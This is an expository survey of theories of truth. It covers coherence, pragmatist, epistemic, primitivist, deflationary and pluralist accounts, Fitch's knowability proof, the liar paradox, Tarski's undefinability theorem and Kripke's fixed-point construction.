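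Young replies that a coherence theorist can accept the fact that people believe S and still deny that this fact makes anything true. The proposition that people believe S is true, like every other true proposition, because it coheres with the specified set. He also thinks the regress is harmless. If "p" is true because it coheres, then "'p' coheres" is true because it coheres too, and so on. But a correspondence theorist has a matching series, in which "'p' corresponds to a fact" itself corresponds to a fact.

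Young seems to be right about the regress. The rest of his reply is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose a community believes S but has never thought about what it believes, so nothing in S bears on whether people believe S. Then people believe S, but the proposition "People believe S" doesn't cohere with S and so isn't true. This violates the T-schema, by which "People believe S" is true if and only if people believe S. Young could answer that real communities have plenty of beliefs about their own beliefs, but then the schema would hold for them more or less by luck.

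### How many sentences did she write that day?

In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter published in 1912, Russell imagined a novelist inventing a past that fits perfectly with everything we know but is quite different from the real one. If fitting with what we know were enough to make a statement true, the invented past would be true. We could rule it out by also requiring that someone believe the statement, but then statements about parts of the real past that everyone has forgotten wouldn't be true either.

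According to the *transcendence objection*, some propositions are true without cohering with anyone's beliefs, so truth isn't coherence with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the proposition that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807. She wrote either ten or some other number, possibly none, so some proposition giving the number is true. But no such proposition coheres with anyone's beliefs, and presumably none ever will. Defining truth as coherence with what people would believe at the limit of inquiry doesn't help much, since even then finite people will have left some questions unanswered.

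Coherence theorists reply that this begs the question. The objector has assumed that a proposition can be true without cohering with any set of beliefs, which is just what they deny. And they don't merely deny it. Young's argument starts from meaning:

1. The conditions under which a proposition is true are the conditions under which speakers make a practice of asserting it.
2. Speakers can make a practice of asserting it only under conditions that they can recognise as justifying it.
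3. The only conditions they can recognise as justifying it are those in which it coheres with their beliefs.

It follows that a proposition is true when it coheres with speakers' beliefs. This argument is better than simply objecting that nobody can step outside their own beliefs, because it is an attempt to explain why truth can't extend beyond what people can recognise. But step 3 assumes a coherence theory of *justification*, which is itself controversial. Step 1 also looks doubtful. Nobody has ever made a practice of asserting that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on a particular Tuesday, yet anyone who knows what a sentence is and can count to ten understands what would make this true.

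A coherence theorist also has to give up the logical rule that an "or" statement is true only if at least one of its parts is. Our beliefs about Austen presumably entail that she wrote some whole number of sentences that day, and no more than a thousand. So "She wrote none, or one, or two ... or a thousand" coheres with the specified set and is true on this theory. But none of its 1,001 parts coheres with the set, so none of them is true. Some philosophers would give up the rule, but the objector can reasonably ask for a stronger argument than Young's before doing the same.

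### Logic and falling snow

Russell's 1912 chapter also contains the *logic objection*. "This tree is a beech" and "This tree is not a beech" don't cohere because the law of contradiction rules out both being true. But if we test the law itself by supposing it false, nothing is incoherent with anything else, and testing for coherence no longer rules anything out. Russell concluded that the laws of logic supply the framework for judging coherence and that their own truth can't depend on coherence.

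The coherence theorist answers that nobody has to suppose the law of contradiction false. People believe that they can reason and communicate, and that they couldn't do so without something like this law. The law therefore fits very well with their beliefs, which is enough to make it true on the coherence theory. Checking this fit requires using the law, so the answer is a poor way to persuade somebody who doubts the law. But a definition of truth doesn't have to persuade doubters, and the answer seems adequate as a defence of the definition.

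Colin McGinn's 2002 objection is harder to answer. According to the coherence theory, "Snow falls from the sky" is true if and only if the belief that snow falls from the sky coheres with other beliefs. According to the T-schema, the same sentence is true if and only if snow falls from the sky. Together, these imply that snow falls from the sky if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs. Apparently, then, snow couldn't fall in a world without believers. McGinn considers this a form of idealism, which he finds absurd.

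The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that McGinn has read "if and only if" as "because". Coherence theorists deny that falling snow makes the sentence true, so they needn't accept his account of what depends on what. This reply seems too quick, because the conclusion about snow follows from the two "if and only if" claims whatever makes the sentence true. Coherence theorists might do better to keep the specified set of beliefs fixed while considering other circumstances. People now believe that snow fell long before anyone had beliefs, and that it would have fallen if nobody had ever existed. Both claims cohere with present beliefs, so both are true on the coherence theory.

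That removes the absurdity about the weather, but on this theory "Snow fell a million years ago" is still true because of what people think today. Paul Thagard's milder complaint, that the theory "gives minds too large a place in constituting truth", still seems fair, though he didn't claim that it was a refutation.

This objection is weaker where objective facts are hard to find anyway. Crispin Wright suggests that a coherence theory is attractive for moral claims, for mathematics, and for conditionals about what would have happened, such as "If the flood had been a metre higher, the bridge would have collapsed". W. V. Quine thought that we can test scientific claims against observation but moral claims only against our other moral standards, so a coherence theory is "evidently the lot of ethics". Someone who holds this view can still accept the correspondence theory for ordinary claims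 about physical things such as snow and bridges.

### Did anyone hold the theory?

Damnjanovic and Candlish (2013), in *The myth of the coherence theory of truth*, argue that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists believed that a proposition's truth consists in its relations to other propositions. An earlier paper, Candlish and Damnjanovic's *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, tells part of the story. Joachim had called his own view a "coherence-theory", but they think Russell's 1907 attack on him gave the theory its modern meaning, on which a proposition is true if it belongs to a coherent set of propositions. The attack also contained the argument that most people still regard as the theory's refutation. Bradley had preferred the word "system" and took up "coherence" only when answering critics who used it.

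On their account, Bradley actually held an *identity theory*, by which a judgement is fully true only if it is identical with reality. He thought that every judgement divides reality into parts and so distorts it. Even a single judgement about everything would still be a description, and would be wholly true only if it stopped being a judgement and became the thing described. Coherence was relevant because Bradley thought that reality is coherent. Stern agrees that Bradley had no coherence theory of truth, and reports that specialists now generally accept this, although they disagree about what theory he did have. In Stern's view, Bradley defended coherence as a test of truth, which people need because perception and memory are fallible and sometimes conflict.

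This means Bradley didn't think that a good enough novel would be true. But Young has held the coherence theory, and has defended it at length under that name. Candlish and Damnjanovic have a further argument that might apply to him. They say that coherence theorists treat the world outside our judgements as irrelevant to truth but still talk as if it were there. If they dropped that world altogether, the favoured set of judgements would be all the reality there was, and to be true would just be to belong to that set, which is an identity theory again. Young doesn't drop it, since he allows that there are objective facts about what people believe. He says only that these facts don't make anything true.

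## Is truth what works, what inquiry would settle on, or nothing that needs defining?

Coherence theorists define truth by how beliefs fit together. The American pragmatists looked instead at whether beliefs survive investigation, or whether the people who hold them do well. Both ideas tie truth to what people can find out, and a short proof published in 1963 raises a problem for any theory that does so. Other philosophers think truth needs no definition, either because it is too basic to have one or because there is too little to define.

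### The opinion that investigators would reach

Charles Sanders Peirce published the first pragmatist account of truth in *Popular Science Monthly* in January 1878. He thought we make an idea clear by working out what practical difference it makes. To call a diamond hard, for example, is to say that many other substances won't scratch it. He applied this method to truth by looking at what happens when people investigate. Scientists who measure the speed of light in different ways may disagree at first, but their results converge as their methods improve. In *How To Make Our Ideas Clear* he defined the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

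On this view, everyone could still end up believing something false. Peirce admitted that human perversity might get everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts, but that claim still wouldn't be the opinion investigation would have produced if people had carried it far enough. Investigation also wouldn't lead people to conclude that Jane Austen was hanged, however well a novelist made the story fit, because, as Peirce wrote elsewhere, the final conclusion "ultimately depends entirely upon the observations". That gives him a better answer to the specification objection than a pure coherence theorist has. But the obvious explanation for why observers converge is that light has a particular speed, which affects everybody's instruments. In that case the speed of light seems to make the figure true, and the agreement is only evidence for it.

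Facts that have left no trace are a more familiar difficulty. Bjerring (2011), in a review of *New Essays on the Knowability Paradox*, imagines a fly in an Australian desert that lost a wing one day in April 1444, which probably no one will ever know. Peirce had considered such buried secrets, and thought it unphilosophical to suppose that any clear question would stay unanswered if investigation went on long enough. He pointed out that until recently nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. But astronomers learned this by analysing starlight that was still arriving, and there is no remaining evidence of the fly's injury to analyse.

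### Beliefs that pay

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James accepted the dictionary's statement that true ideas agree with reality, and asked what this agreement is. He thought the popular view that true ideas copy reality fits some ideas better than others. Someone who looks at a wall clock and then shuts their eyes may have a fair copy of the dial in mind, but unless they are a clockmaker, their idea of the works copies very little. James thought ideas agree with reality by leading people well. Suppose someone lost and starving in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and thinks there is a house at the end of it. For James, the thought is true if following the path would bring them to the house. Most true beliefs are never tested this way, and James compared them to banknotes, which people accept on credit as long as someone could cash them.

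James also called the true "whatever proves itself to be good in the way of belief", which invites counterexamples. Suppose a footbridge could carry thirty people, but everybody in the village believes that it would collapse under ten. The belief prevents overcrowding and does no harm, but it is false. James would answer that a true belief has to be expedient in the long run and on the whole, and has to fit with other beliefs and with later experience. An engineer who load-tests the bridge will have to reject the villagers' belief. This is a good answer for beliefs that somebody eventually tests, but nobody may ever test this one.

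Russell complained that it is far easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking them infallible are good on the whole. This doesn't refute James's definition, since a definition needn't be easy to apply. But it raises another problem, because whether a belief has good effects is itself a question of fact. If "The villagers' belief has good effects" is true only because of the good effects of believing it, James faces the same regress that Walker found in the coherence theory. If it is true because their belief prevents overcrowding, at least one truth doesn't consist in usefulness.

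In the preface to *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James repeated a more careful formula: "True ideas are those that we can assimilate, validate, corroborate and verify." This handles the footbridge, whose real strength people could verify, but not the fly. Donaldson reports in *What was James's Theory of Truth?* that even many admirers of James's other work have concluded that his theory of truth is little more than a tangle of mistakes. Donaldson defends the theory and stresses that James was a pluralist about truth. On a pluralist reading, a formula that fails for the fly might still suit beliefs of other kinds.

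### Justified under ideal conditions

Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), argued that truth can't simply be rational acceptability. Three thousand years ago it was probably rational to believe that the earth is flat, and now it isn't. If truth were rational acceptability, "The earth is flat" would have been true then and false now, so the earth would have changed shape. Putnam proposed instead that truth is "an idealization of rational acceptability" (quoted in Wright 2000, *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*). On this view, a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for judging it. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which engineers can approach but nobody can build.

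Readers have regularly taken Putnam's theory for Peirce's, but Wright says they should never have been confident about this. In Peirce's theory, investigators all converge on one final opinion. Putnam rejected the idea of a convergence that might include humans, extraterrestrials and robots, and according to *Truth and Reality* he doubted that it was even intelligible. His ideal conditions can vary from one statement to the next. For the statement about the fly, they might be good eyesight, daylight and a place in the desert on the right day in 1444, so it doesn't matter that no traces survive.

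Ideal conditions are hard to define, though, without saying that people in them would get the right answer, which would make the definition of truth circular. Creating the conditions can also change the facts. Suppose the fly lost a wing to a lizard, but would have flown off unharmed if a person had come near. Then an observer on the spot would have been justified in believing that it kept both wings, although it lost one. Hiding the observer would fix this example, but not "Nobody ever found out about the fly", because a well-placed observer would have made that false. Putnam himself gave up the theory in the 1990s.

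### If people can know every truth, they do know every truth

Peirce and Putnam both seem committed to the *knowability principle*, that for every truth, it is possible for somebody to know it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Frederic Fitch published a proof in 1963 that this principle has an absurd consequence. An anonymous referee had sent him the argument in 1945, and sixty years later scholars discovered that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church.

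Let "Kp" mean that somebody, at some time, knows that p. Let p be the claim that the fly lost its wing, and suppose that p is true but nobody ever knows it.

1. p and not Kp. (This is the supposition.)
2. If "p and not Kp" is true, then it is possible that K(p and not Kp). (This applies the knowability principle to line 1.)
3. So it is possible that K(p and not Kp).
4. Now suppose that somebody does know it: K(p and not Kp).
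5. Then Kp and K(not Kp), because anyone who knows an "and" statement knows both its parts.
6. Then Kp and not Kp, because people can know only what is true.
7. Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false: not K(p and not Kp).
8. Lines 4 to 7 relied only on logic and on general rules about knowledge, so line 7 is a necessary truth. It is therefore impossible that K(p and not Kp).
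9. Line 8 contradicts line 3. So if the knowability principle is right, line 1 is false, and the same goes for any other claim in place of p. There is no truth that nobody ever knows.
10. So for every p, if p, then Kp.

If somebody had been there, they could have known that the fly lost its wing. But nobody could know that the fly lost its wing *and* nobody ever knows it, because learning the first half would make the second half false.

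Few people believe line 10, so most have reason to reject the knowability principle. Timothy Williamson calls the result an "embarrassment" for certain philosophers who had overlooked a simple counterexample, not a paradox. Others find it puzzling that "somebody could know every truth" is no weaker than "somebody does know every truth", whichever of the two they believe.

Changing the rules about knowledge does little to block the proof. Robert Nozick denied that knowing "A and B" requires knowing A and knowing B, but some versions of the proof don't use that rule. Other versions replace "knows" with "rationally believes", so they are relevant to Putnam, who defined truth in terms of justification rather than knowledge.

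Williamson suggested in 1982 that a defender of the principle could switch to intuitionistic logic, in which "not not p" doesn't imply p. Line 9 still follows, but line 10 doesn't. The defender can say, oddly but consistently, that no truths are unknown and that not all truths are known. But in this logic line 9 also implies that if nobody ever knows that the fly lost its wing, then it didn't lose its wing. This may be tolerable in mathematics, where some philosophers think that truth depends on proof, but it is hard to believe about ordinary physical events.

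In 1985, Dorothy Edgington revised the principle to say that if something is *actually* true, then somebody in some possible situation could know that it is actually true. Without contradiction, someone in another possible situation could watch the fly and also know that, in our situation, it lost its wing unseen. Williamson asked how such a person could think about our situation in particular. When they said "actually", they would be referring to their own situation, and nothing in ours could affect them.

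Neil Tennant restricts the principle to claims that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes "p and not Kp". Critics call this ad hoc. Tennant replies that the interesting question is whether truths can be unknowable for reasons other than logic, and that Fitch's proof doesn't bear on it. Williamson then tried to revive the paradox with a claim that seems to pass Tennant's test: "There is Roman pottery at that spot, and if anyone ever knows that there is, then n is even", where n is the number of books on his desk.

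Suppose there is pottery there and nobody ever knows it. Then Williamson's claim is true, because the condition after its "if" is never met, so by Tennant's principle somebody could know the claim. Anyone who knew it would know about the pottery, and n would then have to be even. A number can't be even in one possible situation and odd in another, so n is even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd. Tennant answers that one of the two claims fails his test. If there are 13 books, knowing the "even" version would require 13 to be even, which is contradictory. His answer seems right, provided that false arithmetic counts as a contradiction.

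Tennant's restriction protects the knowability principle better than it protects a theory of truth. If truth is the same thing as justifiability under ideal conditions, there should be no exceptions, but "The fly lost its wing and nobody ever knows it" is one. Michael Dummett's 2001 proposal handles this case better. He defined truth as knowability only for basic statements and used rules for statements built with "and", "not" and other logical words, much as the logical atomists did with correspondence. On this view, the exception is true because its parts are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on whether the proof goes wrong, or where.

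### Does every definition presuppose truth?

In "The Thought" (1918), Gottlob Frege argued that all definitions of truth fail. Suppose we define a true sentence as one that has some feature F, such as corresponding to a fact. To decide whether "The bridge is 312 metres long" is true, we have to ask whether it is true that the sentence has F. By the definition, that means asking whether the claim that the sentence has F itself has F, and so on. Frege concluded that the content of "true" is probably unique and indefinable.

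The regress would be vicious if we had to answer each question before we could answer the one that led to it. But a surveyor who wants to know whether her sentence corresponds to a fact can just measure the bridge, without also asking whether it is true that the sentence corresponds. Frege himself gave the reason when he said that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". If he is right, the questions in the endless series are all the same question in longer and longer wording. The argument would also make "triangle" indefinable, which nobody believes, because to decide whether a figure is a triangle we could ask whether it is true that it has three straight sides, then whether that is true, and so on.

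A better argument starts from Frege's view that to judge something is to acknowledge that it is true. Applying a definition involves making a judgement, so anyone who applies a definition of truth already has some grasp of truth. A definition therefore could not teach the concept to someone who lacked it entirely. The *property* of truth might still have a nature that a definition could describe.

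Davidson (1996), in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, reached Frege's conclusion by a different argument. He noticed that philosophers puzzled by knowledge take truth for granted, and question it only when it is their topic. He argued that concepts like truth, belief, cause and action are the most elementary ones people have, and was inclined to say that people would have no concepts at all without them. We therefore have no reason to expect to find simpler concepts that define them. Attempts to define courage, beauty and other concepts repeatedly fail in Plato's dialogues, and Davidson thought philosophers were still too influenced by Socrates's demand for definitions. Philosophers call his view *primitivism*.

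Primitivists can still say a good deal about truth by relating it to other things. Davidson modelled his approach on Frank Ramsey's work on probability. Nobody can observe how strongly a person believes something, but Ramsey showed that if a person's preferences among options meet certain conditions of rationality, one can work out from them the strength of both their beliefs and their desires. In Davidson's approach, a theory assigns truth conditions to a speaker's sentences without defining "true", and observers test the theory against what the speaker says and does. If someone regularly assents to "Il pleut" when it is raining and not otherwise, that is evidence that the sentence is true, in their language, if and only if it is raining.

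This method is attractive, but the argument that truth has no definition is less secure. A concept may be indispensable without being simple, and philosophers' past failures to define truth are only weak evidence that they will always fail. Davidson's argument is also about the concept of truth, so a correspondence theorist who is describing the property of being true could accept most of it.

### What the word "true" is for

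Frege's remark about violets can also lead to deflationism. *Frege on Truth and the Imperfection of Language* notes that he thought "true" contributes nothing essential to a thought, and that for this very reason it seems suited to indicate the essence of logic. Deflationists keep only the first claim. In 1927 Ramsey wrote that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered. Davidson quotes W. V. Quine's shorter version, "Truth is disquotation," which means that calling a sentence true has the same effect as removing its quotation marks.

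English still needs the word "true" so that people can endorse claims they can't repeat. Suppose a surveyor's report contains 400 measurements, and a colleague who hasn't read it trusts her completely. He can't repeat her claims, because he doesn't know what they are, but he can say "Everything in the report is true". By the T-schema, this commits him to a very long series of claims: if the report contains "The bridge is 312 metres long", then the bridge is 312 metres long, and so on for every sentence that might be in it. The word "true" lets him say all this in six words. Deflationists say that the word exists for this purpose, and that looking for a deeper nature behind it is a mistake, like treating "nobody" as the name of a person.

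Paul Horwich has given the fullest version of the theory. He applies "true" to propositions, and his axioms are all the uncontroversial instances of "The proposition that p is true if and only if p". ("Uncontroversial" excludes the liar paradox.) Horwich can't write out all the axioms, because there are infinitely many, but he thinks they contain everything there is to know about truth.

Horwich's axioms seem to leave something out. Everyone who understands "true" and "and" accepts that an "and" statement is true only if both its parts are. The axioms imply this for "The bridge is long and the tunnel is dry", and for any other example, but they don't imply the general claim. A proof has finitely many steps, so it can use only finitely many of the axioms, and those are compatible with some other "and" statement being true although one of its parts is false. Tarski had noticed this weakness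 decades earlier in theories built from instances of the T-schema. Horwich replies that anyone who is ready to accept every instance will also accept the generalisation. This is probably right about people, but it adds a principle to the theory, which is awkward for a view on which "true" exists to let us state generalisations.

Critics also argue that truth explains success. An engineer orders a 12-metre beam and it fits the gap, partly because her belief about the gap was true. The deflationist can explain this without the word "true", by saying that she believed the gap was 12 metres wide and it was 12 metres wide. The general claim that people with true beliefs tend to get what they want is then shorthand for many explanations like this one. Critics think that a list of such explanations misses what they have in common. But all they seem to have in common is that somebody believed things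 were a certain way and things were that way, which is just what a deflationist would expect "true" to express.

Davidson sympathised with the deflationists' rejection of other theories but had two objections to Horwich. One was that he couldn't understand the axioms. In "The proposition that Socrates is wise is true if and only if Socrates is wise", the words "Socrates is wise" first form part of a name for a proposition and then appear as an ordinary sentence. The axiom is informative only if the words work the same way both times, and he didn't see how they could.

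Davidson's other objection was about meaning. A deflationist has to explain what sentences mean without using truth, since the T-schema is useful only to people who already understand the sentences in it. Horwich says that understanding a sentence is knowing the conditions for asserting it properly, but he allows that these may include the sentence's being true. Davidson thought this brought truth back in. In his view, knowing what a sentence means involves knowing what would make it true, and nobody had a serious idea of how to build a theory of meaning from use alone, though he acknowledged that some philosophers were more hopeful. If he was right, deflationism fails even though its account of why the word "true" is useful is largely correct.

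### One kind of truth or several?

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright used cases like the tape measure to argue against deflationism. People try to assert what is true and what is justified, and in practice both aims lead them to assert the same things. But a justified claim can be false, so Wright argued that truth is a separate aim and that it makes sense to ask what achieving it consists in. He answered that this may depend on the subject.

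For Wright, any property that fits the platitudes about truth, including the T-schema, is a kind of truth. Correspondence may fit them for claims about bridges, but for claims about what is funny or wrong he suggested *superassertibility*. A claim is superassertible if people could get evidence that justifies it, and it would stay justified however much they added to that evidence or improved it. This resembles Peirce's theory without the final opinion. If a joke is funny, somebody could probably tell, so the example of the fly has no obvious counterpart in claims about what is funny.

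Christine Tappolet pointed out in 1997 that arguments that mix subjects are a problem for this view. One example is the earlier argument that the contractor acted wrongly by knowingly using bad steel. If it is valid, its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. But if "wrongly" claims are true by superassertibility and claims about steel are true by correspondence, it isn't clear which property passes from the premises to the conclusion. Perhaps all the sentences in the argument share a more general kind of truth. But then logic seems to need only that kind, and one may wonder why we need the others.

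Michael Lynch's pluralism accepts a general kind of truth. In *Truth as One and Many* (2009) he treats truth as a role that different properties can play. Similarly, a chess player wins by checkmate and a runner by finishing first, but both win. Valid arguments preserve the general property, which explains how mixed arguments can be valid. "The bridge is 312 metres long and ugly", which belongs to no single subject, can be true because its parts are. This answers Tappolet, but logic now relies only on the general property, and a deflationist will say that the T-schema already describes it. Lynch then needs to show that the particular properties explain something about bridges or ethics that ordinary theories of bridges and ethics don't.

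### How philosophers divide

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deflationary theories have in recent years virtually replaced the correspondence theory's traditional rivals, at least in the space they get in print. But correspondence was well ahead of deflationism in the 2009 survey of philosophers. That survey also offered "epistemic" theories, which define truth by what people could know or justify. Its organisers ran a second survey in 2020, which covered many more departments. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

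| | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 50.8 | 44.4 | 51.4 |
| Deflationary | 24.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| Epistemic | 6.9 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| Other | 17.5 | 26.4 | 16.8 |

The first two columns are the ones to compare, because both count only people who chose a single theory and put those who skipped the question or didn't know the topic under "other". The last column leaves those people out and counts anyone who favoured two theories under both. Support for correspondence fell about six points between the surveys, but support for deflationism didn't rise to match. Some of the growth in "other" may have come from the 2020 form, which made it easier to give more than one answer. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, support for correspondence fell less, from 48.1 to 46.3 per cent, and support for deflationism fell more, from 29.4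 to 24.6 per cent.

In the 2020 survey, people who thought that questions about what exists have weighty, objective answers tended to favour correspondence (a correlation of 0.5) and to reject deflationism (−0.46). Disagreement about truth therefore seems to be partly a disagreement about whether such questions have objective answers.

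## Can a language define its own truth?

Nearly every theory of truth accepts the T-schema, and deflationists rest their whole account on it, but a few of its instances lead to contradiction. Suppose page 7 of the surveyor's notebook contains just one sentence:

The only sentence on page 7 is not true.

Suppose the only sentence on page 7 of a book is "The only sentence on page 7 is not true." If this sentence is true, then the only sentence on page 7 is not true, so the sentence itself is not true. If it is not true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true. This is the liar paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, Aristotle and Cicero both mentioned it, and medieval logicians such as Buridan studied it at length.

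Tarski set out the reasoning so that each assumption is visible. Applied to the notebook, it has three lines:

1. "The only sentence on page 7 is not true" is true if and only if the only sentence on page 7 is not true. (This is an instance of the T-schema.)
2. The only sentence on page 7 is "The only sentence on page 7 is not true". (Anyone can check this by looking.)
3. So the only sentence on page 7 is true if and only if the only sentence on page 7 is not true. (By line 2, two expressions in line 1 stand for the same sentence, so one can replace the other.)

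Line 3 is a contradiction. The argument assumes that:

- the language can name its own sentences, applies "true" to them, and lets speakers assert every instance of the T-schema (Tarski called such a language *semantically closed*);
- the ordinary laws of logic hold;
- line 2 is correct.

The paradox doesn't need line 2. MIT OpenCourseWare's *self reference* gives a version by W. V. Quine that involves no notebook. If you write the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" twice, the first time in quotation marks, you get a sentence that is about itself regardless of what is written elsewhere.

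Banning all sentences that refer to themselves would be too drastic. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, the American logician Saul Kripke (1975) gave the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short". It refers to itself but is meaningful and, he thought, true. Tarski kept ordinary logic and gave up semantically closed languages. Some philosophers give up part of ordinary logic instead. Dialetheists, such as Graham Priest, hold that the liar sentence is both true and false. In ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so they need a weaker logic. Priest popularised a suitable one that Asenjo had proposed in 1966, according to *Notes to Liar Paradox* (Beall, Glanzberg and colleagues, 2026).

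### Defining truth for a small language

Tarski published his definition of truth in Polish in 1933. He required an adequate definition to imply every instance of the T-schema for the language in question, a requirement he called Convention T, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*.

A language with two names, two predicates, "not" and "and" is enough to show how a definition can do this:

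- "b" refers to the bridge, and "t" refers to the tunnel.
- "R" applies to red things, and "D" applies to dry things.
- A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.
- "not A" is true if and only if "A" is not true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if "A" is true and "B" is true.

The rule for "and" makes the sentence "Dt and not Rb" true if and only if "Dt" is true and "not Rb" is true. The rule for "not" makes "not Rb" true if and only if "Rb" is not true. The other rules make "Dt" true if and only if the tunnel is dry, and "Rb" true if and only if the bridge is red. So "Dt and not Rb" is true if and only if the tunnel is dry and the bridge is not red. This is the instance of the T-schema that Tarski wanted, with an English translation of the sentence on the right-hand side.

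Speakers can form infinitely many sentences by repeatedly adding "not" and "and", but these few rules cover all of them. The definition isn't circular, since each rule defines the truth of a sentence in terms of the truth of shorter ones, until only names and predicates are left. Unlike Horwich's list of T-schema instances, the definition also implies general laws, such as that exactly one of "A" and "not A" is true.

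A sentence like "Everything is dry" contains no shorter sentences from which to define its truth. Sentences about each named object wouldn't be enough either, because many things have no name. Its part is "x is dry", which is neither true nor false, but any dry object *satisfies* it. Tarski therefore defined satisfaction first, using the same kind of rules. An object satisfies "x is dry and x is red" if it satisfies both halves, and "Everything is dry" is true if every object satisfies "x is dry".

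The definition is written in English. The small language couldn't express it because it has no names for its own sentences. Tarski called the language under discussion the *object language* and the language of the definition the *metalanguage*.

### The undefinability theorem

A richer object language might seem able to do without a separate metalanguage. The language of arithmetic is a good test. It has numerals, plus, times, equals, "not", "and" and "every number", and we can use it to make statements about its own formulas as well as about numbers. If we give each formula a code number, much as a computer stores a text as a string of digits, statements about formulas become statements about numbers. Kurt Gödel used this method in 1931 and showed, as Kripke puts it, that self-referential sentences are "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself".

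Some formulas have a gap, such as the x in "x is greater than 5". If this formula's code is 2,000, filling the gap with its own code gives "2,000 is greater than 5". Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting n in the gap of the formula whose code is n. A clerk could calculate d by following rules, and arithmetic can express it.

1. Suppose arithmetic has a formula True(x) that holds of the codes of true arithmetical sentences and of no other numbers.
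2. Then "not True(d(x))" is also a formula of arithmetic. Call its code k.
3. Fill its gap with k to get the sentence "not True(d(k))", and call this sentence G.
4. By the definition of d, the number d(k) is the code of G.
5. So G is true if and only if True does not hold of G's code.
6. By line 1, True holds of G's code if and only if G is true.
7. So G is true if and only if G is not true, which is a contradiction.

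No formula of arithmetic can therefore define arithmetical truth. The same argument works for any language that has ordinary logic and can express as much about its own sentences as arithmetic can.

Arithmetic *can* define provability from a given list of axioms, because checking a proof is mechanical. Truth and provability are therefore different. If the axioms are true and the rules of proof preserve truth, every provable sentence is true, so some true sentence is unprovable. Its negation is false and therefore also unprovable. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The usual version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, assumes only consistency: any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove.

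Mathematicians need what Tarski called an "essentially richer" language to define truth for the language of arithmetic. Adding variables for sets of numbers is enough. The richer language can't define its own truth either, so mathematicians need a third language to define truth for the second, and so on up a hierarchy. Alternatively, they can add "true" to a language as an undefined word and give axioms for it, a method Tarski considered acceptable.

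Tarski's theorem shows that no single formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. Arithmetic can still define truth for restricted classes of its own sentences, such as those that assert only that some number passes a mechanical test. The theorem doesn't show that truth is unreal, since its proof assumes that each arithmetical sentence either is or isn't true. Nor does it show that truths are unknowable, since anyone can check that 7 is prime.

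This also rules out some ways of assigning probabilities. A function that gave probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood would amount to a definition of truth, so arithmetic can't define that function. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this argument against certain formal theories of inductive reasoning. No computer could calculate such a function either, because arithmetic can define any function a computer can calculate.

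It is less clear whether the theorem applies to English. Tarski thought that nobody could say exactly which English sentences speakers are entitled to assert, so the question whether English is consistent had no exact meaning. He only guessed that an exactly specified language as close as possible to English would be inconsistent.

### Kripke's construction

English has only one word "true", but a defender of the hierarchy can reply that each use carries an unspoken level: "true₁" for sentences that don't involve truth, "true₂" for sentences that involve at most "true₁", and so on. Kripke objected that speakers often have no way of knowing which level they need. Suppose John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's claim, so each would have to speak at a higher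 level than the other, which is impossible. Yet ordinary listeners may have no trouble judging the two claims. If Dean has said anything else true about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, then Dean's claim is true.

Kripke wanted a single word "true" whose level is not fixed in advance. He allowed sentences to lack a truth value and combined them using rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not A" has no value if "A" has none. "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other has no value, and it is false only if both parts are false. "Snow is white or the only sentence on page 7 is not true" is therefore true.

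The construction starts with a language, L0, in which nobody has yet settled what "true" applies to. Sentences that don't involve truth get their values in the usual way. In the next language, L1, "true" applies to every sentence that was true in L0, and fails to apply to every sentence that was false there. L2 does the same with the sentences of L1. Here is what happens to five sentences:

| Sentence | L0 | L1 | L2 | End |
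|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Snow is white | true | true | true | true |
| B: A is true | none | true | true | true |
| C: B is not true | none | none | false | false |
| D: D is true | none | none | none | none |
| E: E is not true | none | none | none | none |

Once a sentence has a value, it keeps that value, so the set of settled sentences can only grow. After all the numbered stages, Kripke combines their results and continues. The process must eventually stop, because the language has a fixed number of sentences. At that stage, which he called a *fixed point*, "true" applies to exactly the true sentences of the language that contains it. Tarski's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only languages in which every predicate either applies or fails to apply to each thing.

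Sentences that have a value at the end of this process are *grounded*. E, the liar, isn't grounded, because it could get a value only after it already had one. D isn't grounded either, but starting the process with D marked as true gives another consistent fixed point, and starting with D marked as false gives a third. E has no value in any fixed point, and Kripke called such sentences paradoxical.

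Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on facts the speaker doesn't know. Bertrand Russell is said to have asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever uttered. Kripke pointed out that if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was paradoxical rather than false.

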